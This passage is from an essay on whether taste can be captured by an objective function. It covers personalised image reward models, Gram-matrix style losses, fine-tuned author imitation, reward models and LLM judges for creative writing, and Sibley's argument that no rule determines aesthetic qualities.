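The filters sensibly remove choices that are probably careless, such as a preference for a picture of a hand with six fingers. But when two pictures differ only in style, the same filters remove evidence about taste. They would discard the fashion photograph pair if viewers split 60–40 over it, so the model would learn nothing from that pair about either group.

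An even split between two pictures can mean that everybody is nearly indifferent or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. A developer can safely ignore indifference, but two opposed groups need different pictures. Records of each annotator's choices over many pairs would distinguish these cases, because members of the same group would keep making similar choices. HPSv3's bell curves can show that a picture's score is uncertain, but not which people would like the picture.

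### Personalised reward models

Developers can represent personal taste by making the user an input to the reward model along with the picture. Training a separate network for each person would take far more choices than most people supply, so personalised models share most of what they learn across users and represent each person with a short list of numbers called a user embedding.

In a simple version, the numbers are weights on a set of basis rewards that all users share:

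r(x, u) = w₁(u) · r₁(x) + w₂(u) · r₂(x) + … + w_K(u) · r_K(x)

Here x is the picture, u is the user and K is the number of basis rewards. If r₁ is high for fashion photography and r₂ for minimalist drawing, a fan of the photographs might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model that Iigaya and colleagues fitted to ratings of paintings has this form, with 13 chosen features as the basis. A network can learn the basis rewards from everyone's choices, which leaves only K weights to estimate for a new user.

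Two systems describe new users in terms of existing ones. *Premier* (2026) represents a new user as a combination of embeddings from its training set, because results are unstable when the user's history is short. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) presents PAMELA, a model that uses 15 pictures the new user has rated to interpolate between five trained embeddings.

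In the simple weighted-sum version, interpolating between users means averaging their scores. Suppose a newcomer's embedding is 50% of one user's, 30% of a second's and 20% of a third's, and those users score a picture 8, 6 and 3. The newcomer's predicted score is 4 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 6.4. Whatever the percentages, the prediction must fall between 3 and 8, so the method will do worst for people whose taste is unlike that of anyone in the training set.

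*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that uses words instead of embeddings. One model writes explanations of why a user preferred certain images in the past. Another uses these explanations to infer which criteria matter to that user, then compares two new images on those criteria. The system needs no additional training for each user, and users could in principle correct a wrong explanation.

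*PAMELA* reports that its model beats HPSv3 at predicting both individual users' ratings and those of the population. The population test left out the user's identity and demographic profile, so some of the model's advantage probably comes from something other than personalisation, such as training on ratings like those in the test. Running the model with and without user information on the same individual ratings would isolate the benefit of personalisation. *Premier* reports better results than earlier methods, both from human experts and from ViPer, a proxy for users' own judgements. Approval from the users themselves would be stronger evidence.

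Averages over users can also hide failures. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) asked 165 people to judge 100 pairs of photographs each. Participants could choose a photograph, or say that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different. The researchers fitted an older personalised model to 20 of each person's pairs and tested it on the other 80. Average accuracy stayed at about 43%, but its standard deviation across people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. Personalisation improved the predictions for some people and worsened them for others. PAMELA's user-level results are averages across users, so they could hide the same problem.

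Goree and colleagues also conclude that unpersonalised scores represent some people's taste much better than others', because the accuracy of average ratings from an existing dataset ranged from 28.75% to 57.5% across participants. But chance alone could produce a range about this wide. With 80 pairs per person, it produces a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so the results for 165 people would typically run from about 28% to 57% even if the ratings suited everybody equally well. Chance cannot explain the increase in standard deviation to 12.9 points after personalisation.

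It is also hard to tell in advance whom a score will suit. Goree and colleagues tried to predict mismatches from age, gender, race, education, first language and features of the photographs, but together these explained only 2.3% of the variation, and no demographic characteristic had a significant effect. Most participants came through a university mailing list, so a more varied sample might give a different result, but demographics look like a poor guide to someone's taste. Goree and colleagues recommend user studies of specific populations instead of general benchmarks.

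### The case for a common core

People's tastes can differ and still share a common core. About half of the stable variation in ratings of faces is shared among raters, and British and Japanese students gave polygons similar average ratings. David Hume would have looked for this core in the agreement of good critics, but some researchers think it can be found even in machines.

In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) compared how separately trained neural networks represent photographs. Two networks represent pictures alike if the same pictures end up close together in both. One way to measure this is to list a picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Four shared neighbours would give an alignment of 0.4. Rusnak compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with versions of CLIP, which learned from images and captions. Their alignment was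 higher for photographs that people had rated as aesthetic than for unaesthetic or ambiguous ones.

Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis in the order of the physical world. On this view, people's choices about what to photograph and share help networks find that order, but don't create it. A universal aesthetic score could then be more than an average of opinions.

However, the result has a simpler explanation. The aesthetic labels come from AVA, so they record what DPChallenge members liked. Those members also rated most of the LAION predictor's training images. Successful contest photographs often have a sharp, obvious subject, which may make them easier for any network to represent. People also upload and copy attractive pictures more often, as Rusnak points out, so both networks may have been trained on more of them. Matching the photographs for sharpness, clutter and subject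 would test part of this explanation. Repeating the comparison with abstract paintings, or with ratings from people outside DPChallenge, would show whether the result extends beyond one photographic style.

People can also agree for more than one reason. Chamberlain notes that they may share a taste because they have had similar experiences, and describes an experiment in which adults and four-year-olds both spontaneously attended to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* reports that environment, including influences that family members share, seems to entirely determine how typical a person's taste in abstract images is.

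If people acquire the common core of taste through experience, a single score could still work well for faces or landscapes among people with similar backgrounds, but developers would have to test it again before using it for anyone else. A core that came from the physical world should hold everywhere.

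## Style as a loss function, in images and in prose

Taylor and colleagues' advice to treat the LAION predictor as a measure of photorealism depends on distinguishing style from quality. A style objective measures how close a work comes to a reference, such as one painting or one author's books, so a bad work can satisfy it. Adding dashes and capital letters to a dull poem moves it closer to Emily Dickinson's style, and it may end up much closer than a fine sonnet.

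Researchers sometimes need only stylistic closeness. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) proposes using language models to simulate how literary texts vary, and notes that a text can serve this purpose without being good fiction. Simple measures of style are also poor measures of quality. In *What is Good?* (2026), a readability formula put news writing at a US school grade level of 12.2 and literary prose at 7.2, although the literary prose had the higher quality rating. The comparison covered only 30 texts, but it shows that good prose need not be complex.

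### The Gram-matrix loss

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, turned the style of a painting into a loss that a computer could minimise. They started with a neural network trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network has a set of filters, and each filter responds to some feature, such as a colour or a type of line, at every position in the picture. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the loss uses the sums

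G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

for every pair of filters i and j. The table of these sums is called a Gram matrix. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) explains each entry as how often two features appear together, although it also depends on how strong the responses are.

Suppose that one filter responds to orange and another to wavy lines, and that a picture has only three positions.

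| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wavy lines | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The entry for orange with itself is 1² + 2² + 0² = 5, and the entry for wavy lines with themselves is 0² + 1² + 3² = 10. The entry for orange with wavy lines is 1×0 + 2×1 + 0×3 = 2.

Moving the third position to the front gives 0, 1, 2 for orange and 3, 0, 1 for wavy lines. Each sum has the same terms in a different order, so the entries are still 5, 10 and 2. Any other shuffle of whole positions also leaves the matrix unchanged. Reordering only the wavy lines, to 1, 3, 0, while orange stays at 1, 2, 0, keeps the total amount of each the same. But the entry for the two together rises to 1×1 + 2×3 + 0×0 = 7 because more of the wavy lines are now orange.

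The loss for one layer compares the new picture's matrix G with the painting's matrix A:

E = Σ (G_ij − A_ij)² / (4N²M²)

N is the number of filters and M is the number of positions. The shuffled picture has a loss of zero. In the picture with reordered lines, one entry differs by 5 and appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is (25 + 25)/(4 × 4 × 9), or about 0.35. The full style loss is a weighted sum over several layers.

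To make a picture, Gatys and colleagues began with random noise and adjusted its pixels to reduce a combination of two losses:

total loss = α · content loss + β · style loss

The content loss compares an image's filter responses with those of a photograph, position by position. It is half the sum of the squared differences, so it would be 10 for the shuffled picture above, even though the style loss is zero. One example combines a photograph of houses by the river in Tübingen with the style of *The Scream*. The resulting image keeps the arrangement of the houses but has the painting's colours and local patterns.

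The style loss therefore captures colour and texture but not composition. Filters in higher layers respond to larger areas, so the loss can capture a whole swirl of paint, but not its position in the picture. In Goya's *The Third of May 1808*, swapping the positions of the man in the white shirt and a patch of dark hillside would change the Gram matrix only slightly, through the new edges around each piece, even though the soldiers would no longer be aiming at him and the picture would lose most of its meaning.

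The loss also does not measure merit, since any painting, good or bad, has a style loss of zero when compared with itself.

*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) applied the same statistics to sorting paintings by style. Later measures replace the Gram matrix with a network trained to give similar lists of numbers to pictures in the same style. Such a network can use composition if it helps identify the style. To generate pictures, developers now usually fine-tune a generator on examples, as Krea did, or give it a reference picture along with the prompt. The examples define the style, so nobody has to specify what it consists of.

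### Models trained on one author's books

A language model can learn an author's style by learning to predict the author's words. Its loss is −ln p, the same form as the loss for annotators' choices, but p is now the probability the model gave to the author's next word. Unlike the Gram matrix, this loss depends on order, so shuffling the words would change it.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's excerpts. Since the description supplies the content, the model mostly has to learn how the author would express it.

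The study compared the results with work by 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. Each writer received 20 excerpts by a well-known author, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content, then wrote up to 450 words in that style. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of them fine-tuned, received the same instructions.

The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also read the original author's passage and picked the closer imitation. To judge quality, they saw only the two excerpts and picked the better written one. The MFA writers never judged their own work. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

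| Readers | Question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The study gives the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and those for prompted AI can be calculated from its odds ratios. The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than the percentages do. When MFA-trained readers judged style, they preferred fine-tuned AI by slightly less than three to one, but the odds ratio is 8.16. It divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74), which squares the preference.

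Fine-tuning improved style more than quality. Across the 30 authors, the median increase in the share of readers choosing the AI text was 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. Style improved for 29 authors but quality for only 24, so for at least five authors the AI text became a closer imitation without becoming better liked. The figures for each author come from only a few excerpts, but they fit the view that style and quality are different targets.

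Fine-tuning may have improved quality partly by removing a bad style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as more like AI writing, while general readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the MFA-trained readers' aversion.

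The two groups' preferences would also produce different objective functions. General readers slightly preferred the prompted AI's writing, which MFA-trained readers rejected about three times out of four. General readers also hardly agreed with each other about quality. Their agreement (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.08 for prompted AI and 0.12 for fine-tuned AI, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among MFA-trained readers. As with abstract paintings, a score that matched general readers' average preference would often be wrong about what an individual reader prefers.

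The result is weaker evidence about original writing than the study's title implies. The human writers were imitating another author, with the content already decided, so the study compared human pastiche with AI pastiche. The fine-tuned models had also trained on all of an author's books, while the writers' instructions included only 20 excerpts. And a 450-word passage cannot show whether a human or an AI could sustain a plot.

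### A quality score learned from edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) tried to measure quality directly. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after editing. An edit implies a preference, since the editor presumably thought the new version was better.

Their best reward model learned two tasks from 1,000 of these examples. Given both versions, it had to identify the edited one, with a loss of −ln P as in the Bradley–Terry model. Given a single paragraph, it had to predict the score, with the squared error as the loss.

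They tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table compares it with the Pangram detector, which was not trained on judgements of quality and picked the text in each pair that looked less like AI writing.

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | AI writing with human or other AI writing | 80.6% | 72.6% |
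| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and their imitators | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | AI responses, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The average of 74.3% overstates how well the reward model judges quality, because recognising AI writing is enough to get a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror. Without that dataset, the averages are 67.9% for the reward model and 56.2% for the detector. The reward model has therefore learned more than how to avoid an AI style, though it is still wrong about a third of the time. Its chance-level result on LM Arena suggests that professional editors and the public want different things.

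A test with nine professional writers gave similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 AI drafts, generated 20 revisions of each and used the reward model to choose the best. Without seeing the scores, the writers ranked this revision, a random revision and the original draft. The average ranks were 1.58 for the chosen revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66% of the time. An individual writer's preference matched the scores 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

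For a later analysis, they retrained the model with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave passages by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, well above the medians for AI models working from short prompts. But the labels were based on the writers' literary standing, regardless of each paragraph's quality, so the model may have learned to recognise a literary manner. Scoring weak paragraphs by famous authors and strong ones by unknown authors would test this.

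### Does removing errors make scorers worse?

A scorer can often pick the better of two texts by spotting mistakes, which has little to do with taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, including poems, stories and advertisements. It excludes texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Three annotators rated each remaining text from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and at least two had to agree on which text in a pair was better.

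Four reward models that output a single score averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, both little better than guessing. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing averaged 67% in English. The best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, since such models score about 95% on RewardBench, which tests things like safety and factual accuracy. But this compares two different tasks, and a direct test would score the same pairs with and without errors. The results may also contain a mistake, because two of the four single-score models have identical English accuracy in seven of the eight genres.

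Evidence from human-written stories points the other way. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories for shared prompts and vote on them. In each pair, the story with more votes is the newer one, so its lead does not come from having had more time to collect votes. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the less popular stories.

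A scorer can therefore predict preferences without relying on errors, at least for stories like those in its training data. General-purpose reward models do poorly on creative writing, but either the absence of errors or a lack of relevant training could explain this.

Results from the two benchmarks also conflict on whether reasoning helps models judge writing. Models that reasoned first did best on WritingPreferenceBench, but Fein and colleagues found that adding written reasoning lowered a trained model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues' comparison is better because the models that Ying and colleagues compared differed in their training as well as in whether they reasoned.

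Poor reasons may be part of the problem. A model choosing between two texts will be right half the time by luck, so rewarding only correct choices can reinforce bad critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover. The scoring model earns a bonus when its choice is right and its critique covers those points:

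bonus ∝ 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points a critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three right, one missed and one wrong would score 6/9, or 0.67. Li and colleagues report improvements over their baselines on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench.

Some scorers transfer poorly. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models could pick the best of four stories, where random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, but the reward model trained on edited paragraphs scored only 24.0%. *StoryAlign*'s own model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%. Existing scorers did much worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the others by AI. However, many of the rankings came from language models and were then checked by people, so high accuracy may partly reflect agreement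 with those models' preferences.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 526 examples from WritingPreferenceBench. Without a list of criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 scored 59.1% and the best judge, a version of Qwen3-32B, scored 63.9%. Adding criteria helped GPT-5.2 by nearly five points but made little difference to most of the others. Swapping the order of the two texts made GPT-5.2 contradict itself on 46% of the pairs. Consistency alone did not make a judge accurate, since Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 10.6% of the pairs but had an accuracy of just 55.9%.

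The question a judge is asked also matters. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), judges given further training failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, although their base models passed. When given scrambled text, some of the trained judges kept choosing the same answer position.

### A forgery, a pastiche and a change of manner

An exact copy of a painting has a style loss of zero, which is correct if the loss measures only style. The copy may be worth less than the original, but that depends on facts about its history that the loss does not include. A forgery can also be a new painting in an old master's style. Han van Meegeren sold several forged Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s, and leading experts accepted them as genuine. If a style measure is learned from Vermeer's accepted works, including a forgery among them changes the result.

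Suppose a single number describes style, and 34 genuine paintings average 2 while six forgeries each score 5. Each forgery is 3 away from the genuine average. If somebody adds the forgeries to the reference set, the average rises to 2.45 and each forgery is only 2.55 away. Each accepted forgery therefore makes the next one look more authentic. A style measure can help to identify an artist's work, but only after somebody has decided which works to learn from.

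A pastiche openly imitates an author's style, but which pastiche scores best depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose that an author's sentences average 10 words and other writers' average 20. A measure of distance from the author's average gives its best score to 10-word sentences. A classifier trained to distinguish this author from the others may score five-word sentences even higher, because they are even less like the other writers' sentences. Maximising the classifier's score would therefore produce a parody. Neither method measures the quality of the sentences.

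Artists also depart from their own styles. Gatys and colleagues took J. M. W. Turner's style from one fairly early painting, *The Shipwreck of the Minotaur*. By the time Turner painted *Rain, Steam and Speed* (1844), haze and light had largely replaced solid forms in his work. A style loss based on the shipwreck could easily be lower for a competent imitator's stormy sea than for Turner's own late paintings.

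Averaging over Turner's whole career would not solve this. If his early paintings score 2 and his late ones 8, the average is 5. Both groups are then at a squared distance of 9 from the average, while a picture that scores 5 is at a distance of zero, even though Turner never painted that way. Measuring the distance to the nearest painting would fix the problem, but only once the late paintings exist. A language model trained on a living author's complete works has the same limitation. If her next novel abandons the style of the earlier ones, the model will give it a high loss, whether the novel is a decline or the best thing she has written.

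## The argument that no rule determines what is beautiful

When an author changes her style, readers can judge the new book by reading it, without needing a model of her earlier books. Many philosophers have thought that people judge all beauty this way, by looking or listening rather than by applying rules. Some have added that no such rules exist, which seems to leave nothing for an objective function to capture.

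The argument developed in the eighteenth century, partly in opposition to French literary theorists known as *les géomètres*, who wanted criticism to have the rigour that Descartes had brought to physics. One of them, Terrasson, wrote in 1715 that mathematics was the best preparation for criticism. In 1719 Jean-Baptiste Dubos compared a poem to a ragout. He argued that people can tell whether a stew is good by tasting it, without knowing the rules of cookery, and that nobody decides by settling the geometrical principles of flavour and measuring the proportions of the ingredients.

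The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "immediacy thesis" for the view that people sense beauty much as they sense that tea is sweet, rather than inferring it from principles. Immanuel Kant defended this view in 1790. He wrote that if a poem fails to please him and its author cites famous critics whose rules prove it beautiful, he will stop his ears, "listen to no reasons and arguments" and sooner believe that the rules are false. He would presumably treat a score from HPSv3 the same way. Someone who has looked hard at a picture and found it dull need not call it beautiful because it scored 12, though the score might be a reason to look again.

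A play is much more complicated than a stew, and it takes reasoning to follow the plot and notice how one scene echoes another. David Hume answered this objection by separating understanding a work from judging it. A critic may need a great deal of reasoning to grasp what is in the play, but once they have grasped it, they feel its beauty without further inference.

The immediacy thesis describes how people judge, but it leaves open whether their judgements follow a pattern. Hume and Francis Hutcheson accepted the thesis and still believed that taste follows general principles, which researchers could discover by observation. Similarly, a cook could predict which stews people will enjoy, even though no diner consults the prediction. Kant denied that such principles exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, he thought that no objective property makes a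 thing beautiful and traced the agreement people expect from one another to the human mind. A learned objective function is the sort of thing Hume and Hutcheson might have looked for, so its opponents need an argument that the pattern doesn't exist or that nobody could find it.

### Sibley's argument

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, came closest to supplying one. His subject is words such as "delicate", "balanced" and "garish", which take some sensitivity to apply. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can tell that a vase is pale and curved, but some of those people will fail to see that it is delicate. His argument has roughly these steps:

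1. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A vase is delicate because of things like its colour and its curve, and it is always fair to ask which features are responsible.
2. Many ordinary words have no strict definition but still have conditions. Being good at chess counts towards intelligence and never against it, and if someone has enough abilities of this kind, nobody can deny that they are intelligent.
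3. Aesthetic words lack even these loose conditions. A listener can accept a full description of a vase's shape and colours and still wonder whether it is delicate.
4. Some features, such as paleness and slimness, are characteristic of delicacy. But they are equally characteristic of things that are insipid or anaemic, so a vase can have all of them without being delicate.
5. More detail would not help, because the quality depends on this exact combination of colours and shapes. The very colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.
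6. Therefore, no set of non-aesthetic features is enough to justify applying an aesthetic word, and people need taste to apply it.

Sibley contrasts aesthetic words with legal terms such as "contract". An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress cancels it, so a lawyer who knows that nothing of the kind happened can conclude that there is a contract. But knowing that a vase has no clumsy angles or harsh colours would not be enough to conclude that it is graceful.

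Two of his examples are especially hard to capture in a formula. One poem is powerful because of its regular metre and rhyme, and another is monotonous for the same reason. A failed picture in the manner of Edgar Degas may resemble a successful one in line, colour and technique more than either resembles a successful picture by Jean-Honoré Fragonard. Two works can therefore have similar ordinary features but differ greatly in quality.

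Sibley allows some exceptions. A description can rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a painting that consists only of a few very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. Simple rules also work within narrow classes of object, such as the rule that a thinner wine glass is more delicate, other things being equal. In a footnote, he adds that a vivid enough description of a face with one eye missing and a nose covered in warts might establish that it is ugly.

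That footnote points to a weakness in the third step. The phrase "pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled" doesn't settle whether a vase is delicate, but it fits thousands of different vases. A list of every pixel in a photograph of the vase fits only one image. A reader of the list would still wonder whether the vase was delicate, but perhaps only because nobody can picture a vase from a list of numbers. Someone who could would be in much the same position as someone looking at the photograph.

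### From conditions to functions

Sibley was writing about how people use words. The conclusion that no objective function can capture taste requires another premise. That premise might be that if a function scored every work correctly, its workings would supply the kind of conditions that aesthetic words lack.

If a function gives 7 or more to all delicate vases and to no others, then scoring at least 7 is technically a sufficient condition for a vase to be delicate. But Sibley meant conditions that a person could understand and cite as grounds for a judgement. A network with millions of adjustable numbers provides no such grounds. Nobody could learn what "delicate" means by reading the numbers, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt the score until they had seen the vase. Sibley's claim about conditions can therefore be true even if such a function exists.

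His own first step gives a reason to think that it does exist. Suppose that two prints are identical down to the last dot, and the same viewer sees each of them in the same context. If delicacy depends on the print, the viewer and the context, then either both prints are delicate or neither is. Dorsch (2013), in *Non-Inferentialism about Justification*, accepts that someone who knows the aesthetic qualities of one object can infer that an exact duplicate has them too. Pairing every combination with the judgement that goes with it therefore gives a function:

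judgement = f(work, viewer, context)

The context has to include how the work came to be made, since Kendall Walton and Arthur Danto argued that things that look identical can differ because of their history. If a viewer's judgement varies at random, the function can return a probability.

This dependence reply supports the representation claim, for a given viewer and context, but does very little to support the learning claim. The function could be an enormous table with no pattern in it. A black-and-white picture on an eight-by-eight grid has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, or about 18 quintillion. Nobody could fill in a table that long, and nobody could predict the missing entries from the others unless similar pictures tended to get similar judgements.

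Sibley rejects something close to the learning claim. He agrees that people learn aesthetic words from examples, but denies that the examples can give them any principles, "however complex", that will guide them reliably in new cases. He also denies that extreme complexity is the only obstacle. His evidence is that the same feature can help one work and harm another, so his argument depends on what such reversals rule out.

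### Regular metre, with numbers

Suppose readers score four poems for strength. Two have a regular metre (m = 1) and two don't (m = 0). In one poem of each kind, the sentences vary in length and run over the ends of the lines (v = 1). In the other, every sentence stops where the line does (v = 0).

| | Sentences stop at line ends (v = 0) | Sentences run over (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular metre (m = 0) | 5 | 5 |
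| Regular metre (m = 1) | 3 | 8 |

A weighted sum has the form a + b·m + c·v, so making the metre regular always changes the score by b. The first column requires b to be −2 and the second requires it to be +3, so no weighted sum of m and v fits these poems. Adding the product of the two features solves the problem:

strength = 5 − 2m + 5mv

A regular metre lowers a poem's score by 2 when v is 0 and raises it by 3 when v is 1. The formula gives the right score for all four poems.

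A formula in which each feature always counts the same way therefore cannot account for reversals. George David Birkhoff's measure always rewards vertical symmetry in a polygon, and the infographic checklist that Gao and colleagues developed always deducts points for overlapping policies, even if a designer had a good reason to overlap them. A neural network can account for reversals because each layer combines the results of the previous one, so the effect of one feature can depend on many others.

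*Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010) separates the dispute over whether there are general principles from the dispute over whether reasons are holistic, meaning that a feature can count in favour of one work and against another. The formula for the four poems is holistic but is still a general rule. Sibley's examples are good evidence for holism, but holism alone does not exclude a rule.

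Sibley could reply that some third feature will reverse the effect again. In a nursery rhyme, for example, a regular metre with a stop at every line end may be just right. More product terms can represent that too, but the number of terms grows quickly. With the 13 features that Iigaya and colleagues used for paintings, each either present or absent, a formula with a term for every combination would have 2¹³, or 8,192, coefficients. It could fit any set of judgements about those features, but their laboratory participants rated only 1,001 paintings each. A model can learn from that many ratings only if most of the possible interactions are weak or follow some pattern.

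How often a feature's effect reverses from one work to another is an empirical question. Sibley's examples cannot be used to estimate this because he chose them to show that reversals occur. Iigaya and colleagues got only a modest improvement from adding products of features, which is some evidence that reversals among broad features are less common than Sibley's examples suggest. However, their participants reported how much they liked paintings, not whether the paintings were delicate or powerful.

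### Someone who guesses well

Sibley considers a person who has no taste and wants to hide it. The person watches carefully what other people call delicate, works out some generalisations, and often says the right thing. Developers train a reward model in much the same way.

According to Sibley, such a person has guessed that a vase is delicate without seeing that it is. A slight change to the vase could upset their calculations without warning. Other people could tell them that a clumsy vase was delicate, make up an explanation, and get away with it. The person would have no more reason to choose tasteful things for themselves than a deaf person has to avoid noisy places. If everyone were like this, nobody would have any use for the word "delicate".

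Sibley overstates how unreliable this person would be. He says they might frequently be right, but then adds that they "might as easily have been wrong as right". If they are frequently right, the second remark can only mean that they cannot be sure in any particular case. HPSv3 is about two-thirds accurate on ImageRewardDB. Although this measures how well it predicts preferences rather than whether it recognises delicacy, it shows that a system can be well short of certainty and still do better than chance.

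The charge that the person has not seen the delicacy matters more to the adequacy claim, as Dorsch's discussion of colour helps to explain. Someone can infer that a surface is red from the wavelengths of light it reflects, but only because people have already looked at surfaces and matched their colours with wavelengths. A scorer likewise gets whatever authority it has from the people who looked at the training pictures. If they consistently labelled clumsy vases as delicate, the deception that Sibley describes would occur on a larger scale. The scorer would learn the mistake and still appear highly accurate when tested on other vases they had labelled.

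Rusnak, who holds that beauty has an objective basis, gives machines a bigger role. On that view, deep learning systems can "perceive" representations of beauty at scale and so refine and expand human ideas of it. Sibley would probably call this more guessing, but he also suggests how someone might begin to show that it isn't. If a person applied the rule about thin glass, he would hesitate to say they had a real notion of delicacy until they could discern it where no rule was available. Researchers could train a scorer on judgements of glassware and fabrics, then test whether it recognised delicacy in handwriting or dance. Success would be hard to attribute to a rule about thinness. It would not answer Sibley's point about choosing tasteful things, because a scorer has no use for the things it scores.

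### Are there principles of criticism?

Critics give reasons, and reasons usually appeal to something general. Yet when a critic praises a painting for the wavelike outline of the figures in its foreground, nobody believes that such an outline makes every painting better, as Arnold Isenberg pointed out in 1949. He thought the critic was giving directions for looking, so that other people would notice how the figures fit together and see the merit for themselves. Sibley similarly lists the ways critics persuade people, which include pointing to flecks of colour, trying one metaphor after another and sweeping an arm.

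Isenberg also claimed that no purely descriptive statement could assure anyone in advance that they would like a work better if the statement were true. Sibley called this "highly questionable". Sibley had set aside personal liking and overall verdicts, and was arguing only about qualities such as delicacy, so his argument doesn't directly address a scorer of preferences like HPSv3. The argument could be extended to preferences on the grounds that people like pictures for their delicacy or power, so if no rule determines those qualities, none determines liking either. But the extended argument has the same gap as the original, because a lack of conditions doesn't imply the lack of a function.

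Monroe Beardsley defended general principles. He held that exactly three properties always add to a work's value: unity, complexity and the intensity of its "regional qualities", roughly its expressiveness (Jovanović, 2015, *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*). An increase in one always improves the work if the other two don't decrease. Like a vector reward without weights, this principle leaves many pairs of works unranked, such as when one has more unity and the other more complexity. Even with weights, a machine would first have to measure the three properties, and "unified" is on Sibley's list of words that take taste to apply.

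Sibley thought Beardsley's principles were false because the properties of a work interact, as when comic episodes weaken a tragedy. He still believed that some properties are merits by nature. "It's good because it's comic" makes sense without further explanation, unlike "it's good because it's yellow". If the comedy harms a particular work, the critic has to explain why.

Dickie (1989) developed a theory of how to judge art, largely by working through Beardsley's writings. His principles state that certain properties, in isolation from a work's other properties, are always merits. Let k stand for how comic a play is and s for how sombre it is, and suppose that comedy changes the play's value by

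2k − 5ks

Dickie's principle requires the first coefficient, which measures the effect of comedy alone, to be positive, because comedy must improve a play that has no other evaluative property. It doesn't limit the second, which measures how sombreness changes that effect. In this example, one unit of comedy adds 2 to the value of a play with no sombre side (s = 0) and subtracts 3 from that of a sombre one (s = 1). Jovanović objects that hardly any work has only one evaluative property, so a principle about properties in isolation reveals little about real plays. *The character and role of principles in the evaluation of art* (2002) argues that Dickie's account fails, as does any other account on which critics infer a work's merit from principles.

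Mothersill (1984) argued in *Beauty Restored* that there are true judgements of taste but no laws of taste. Zangwill (2023), in *Notes to Aesthetic Judgment*, finds it hard to be gripped by the puzzle of how there can be truths without laws. Given the dependence reply, the puzzle may be less deep than it looks, because every entry in an enormous table of judgements could be true even if no short law summarised the table. Mothersill's position is therefore compatible with the representation claim. It threatens the learning claim only if taste also lacks the rough regularities that a statistical model can use.

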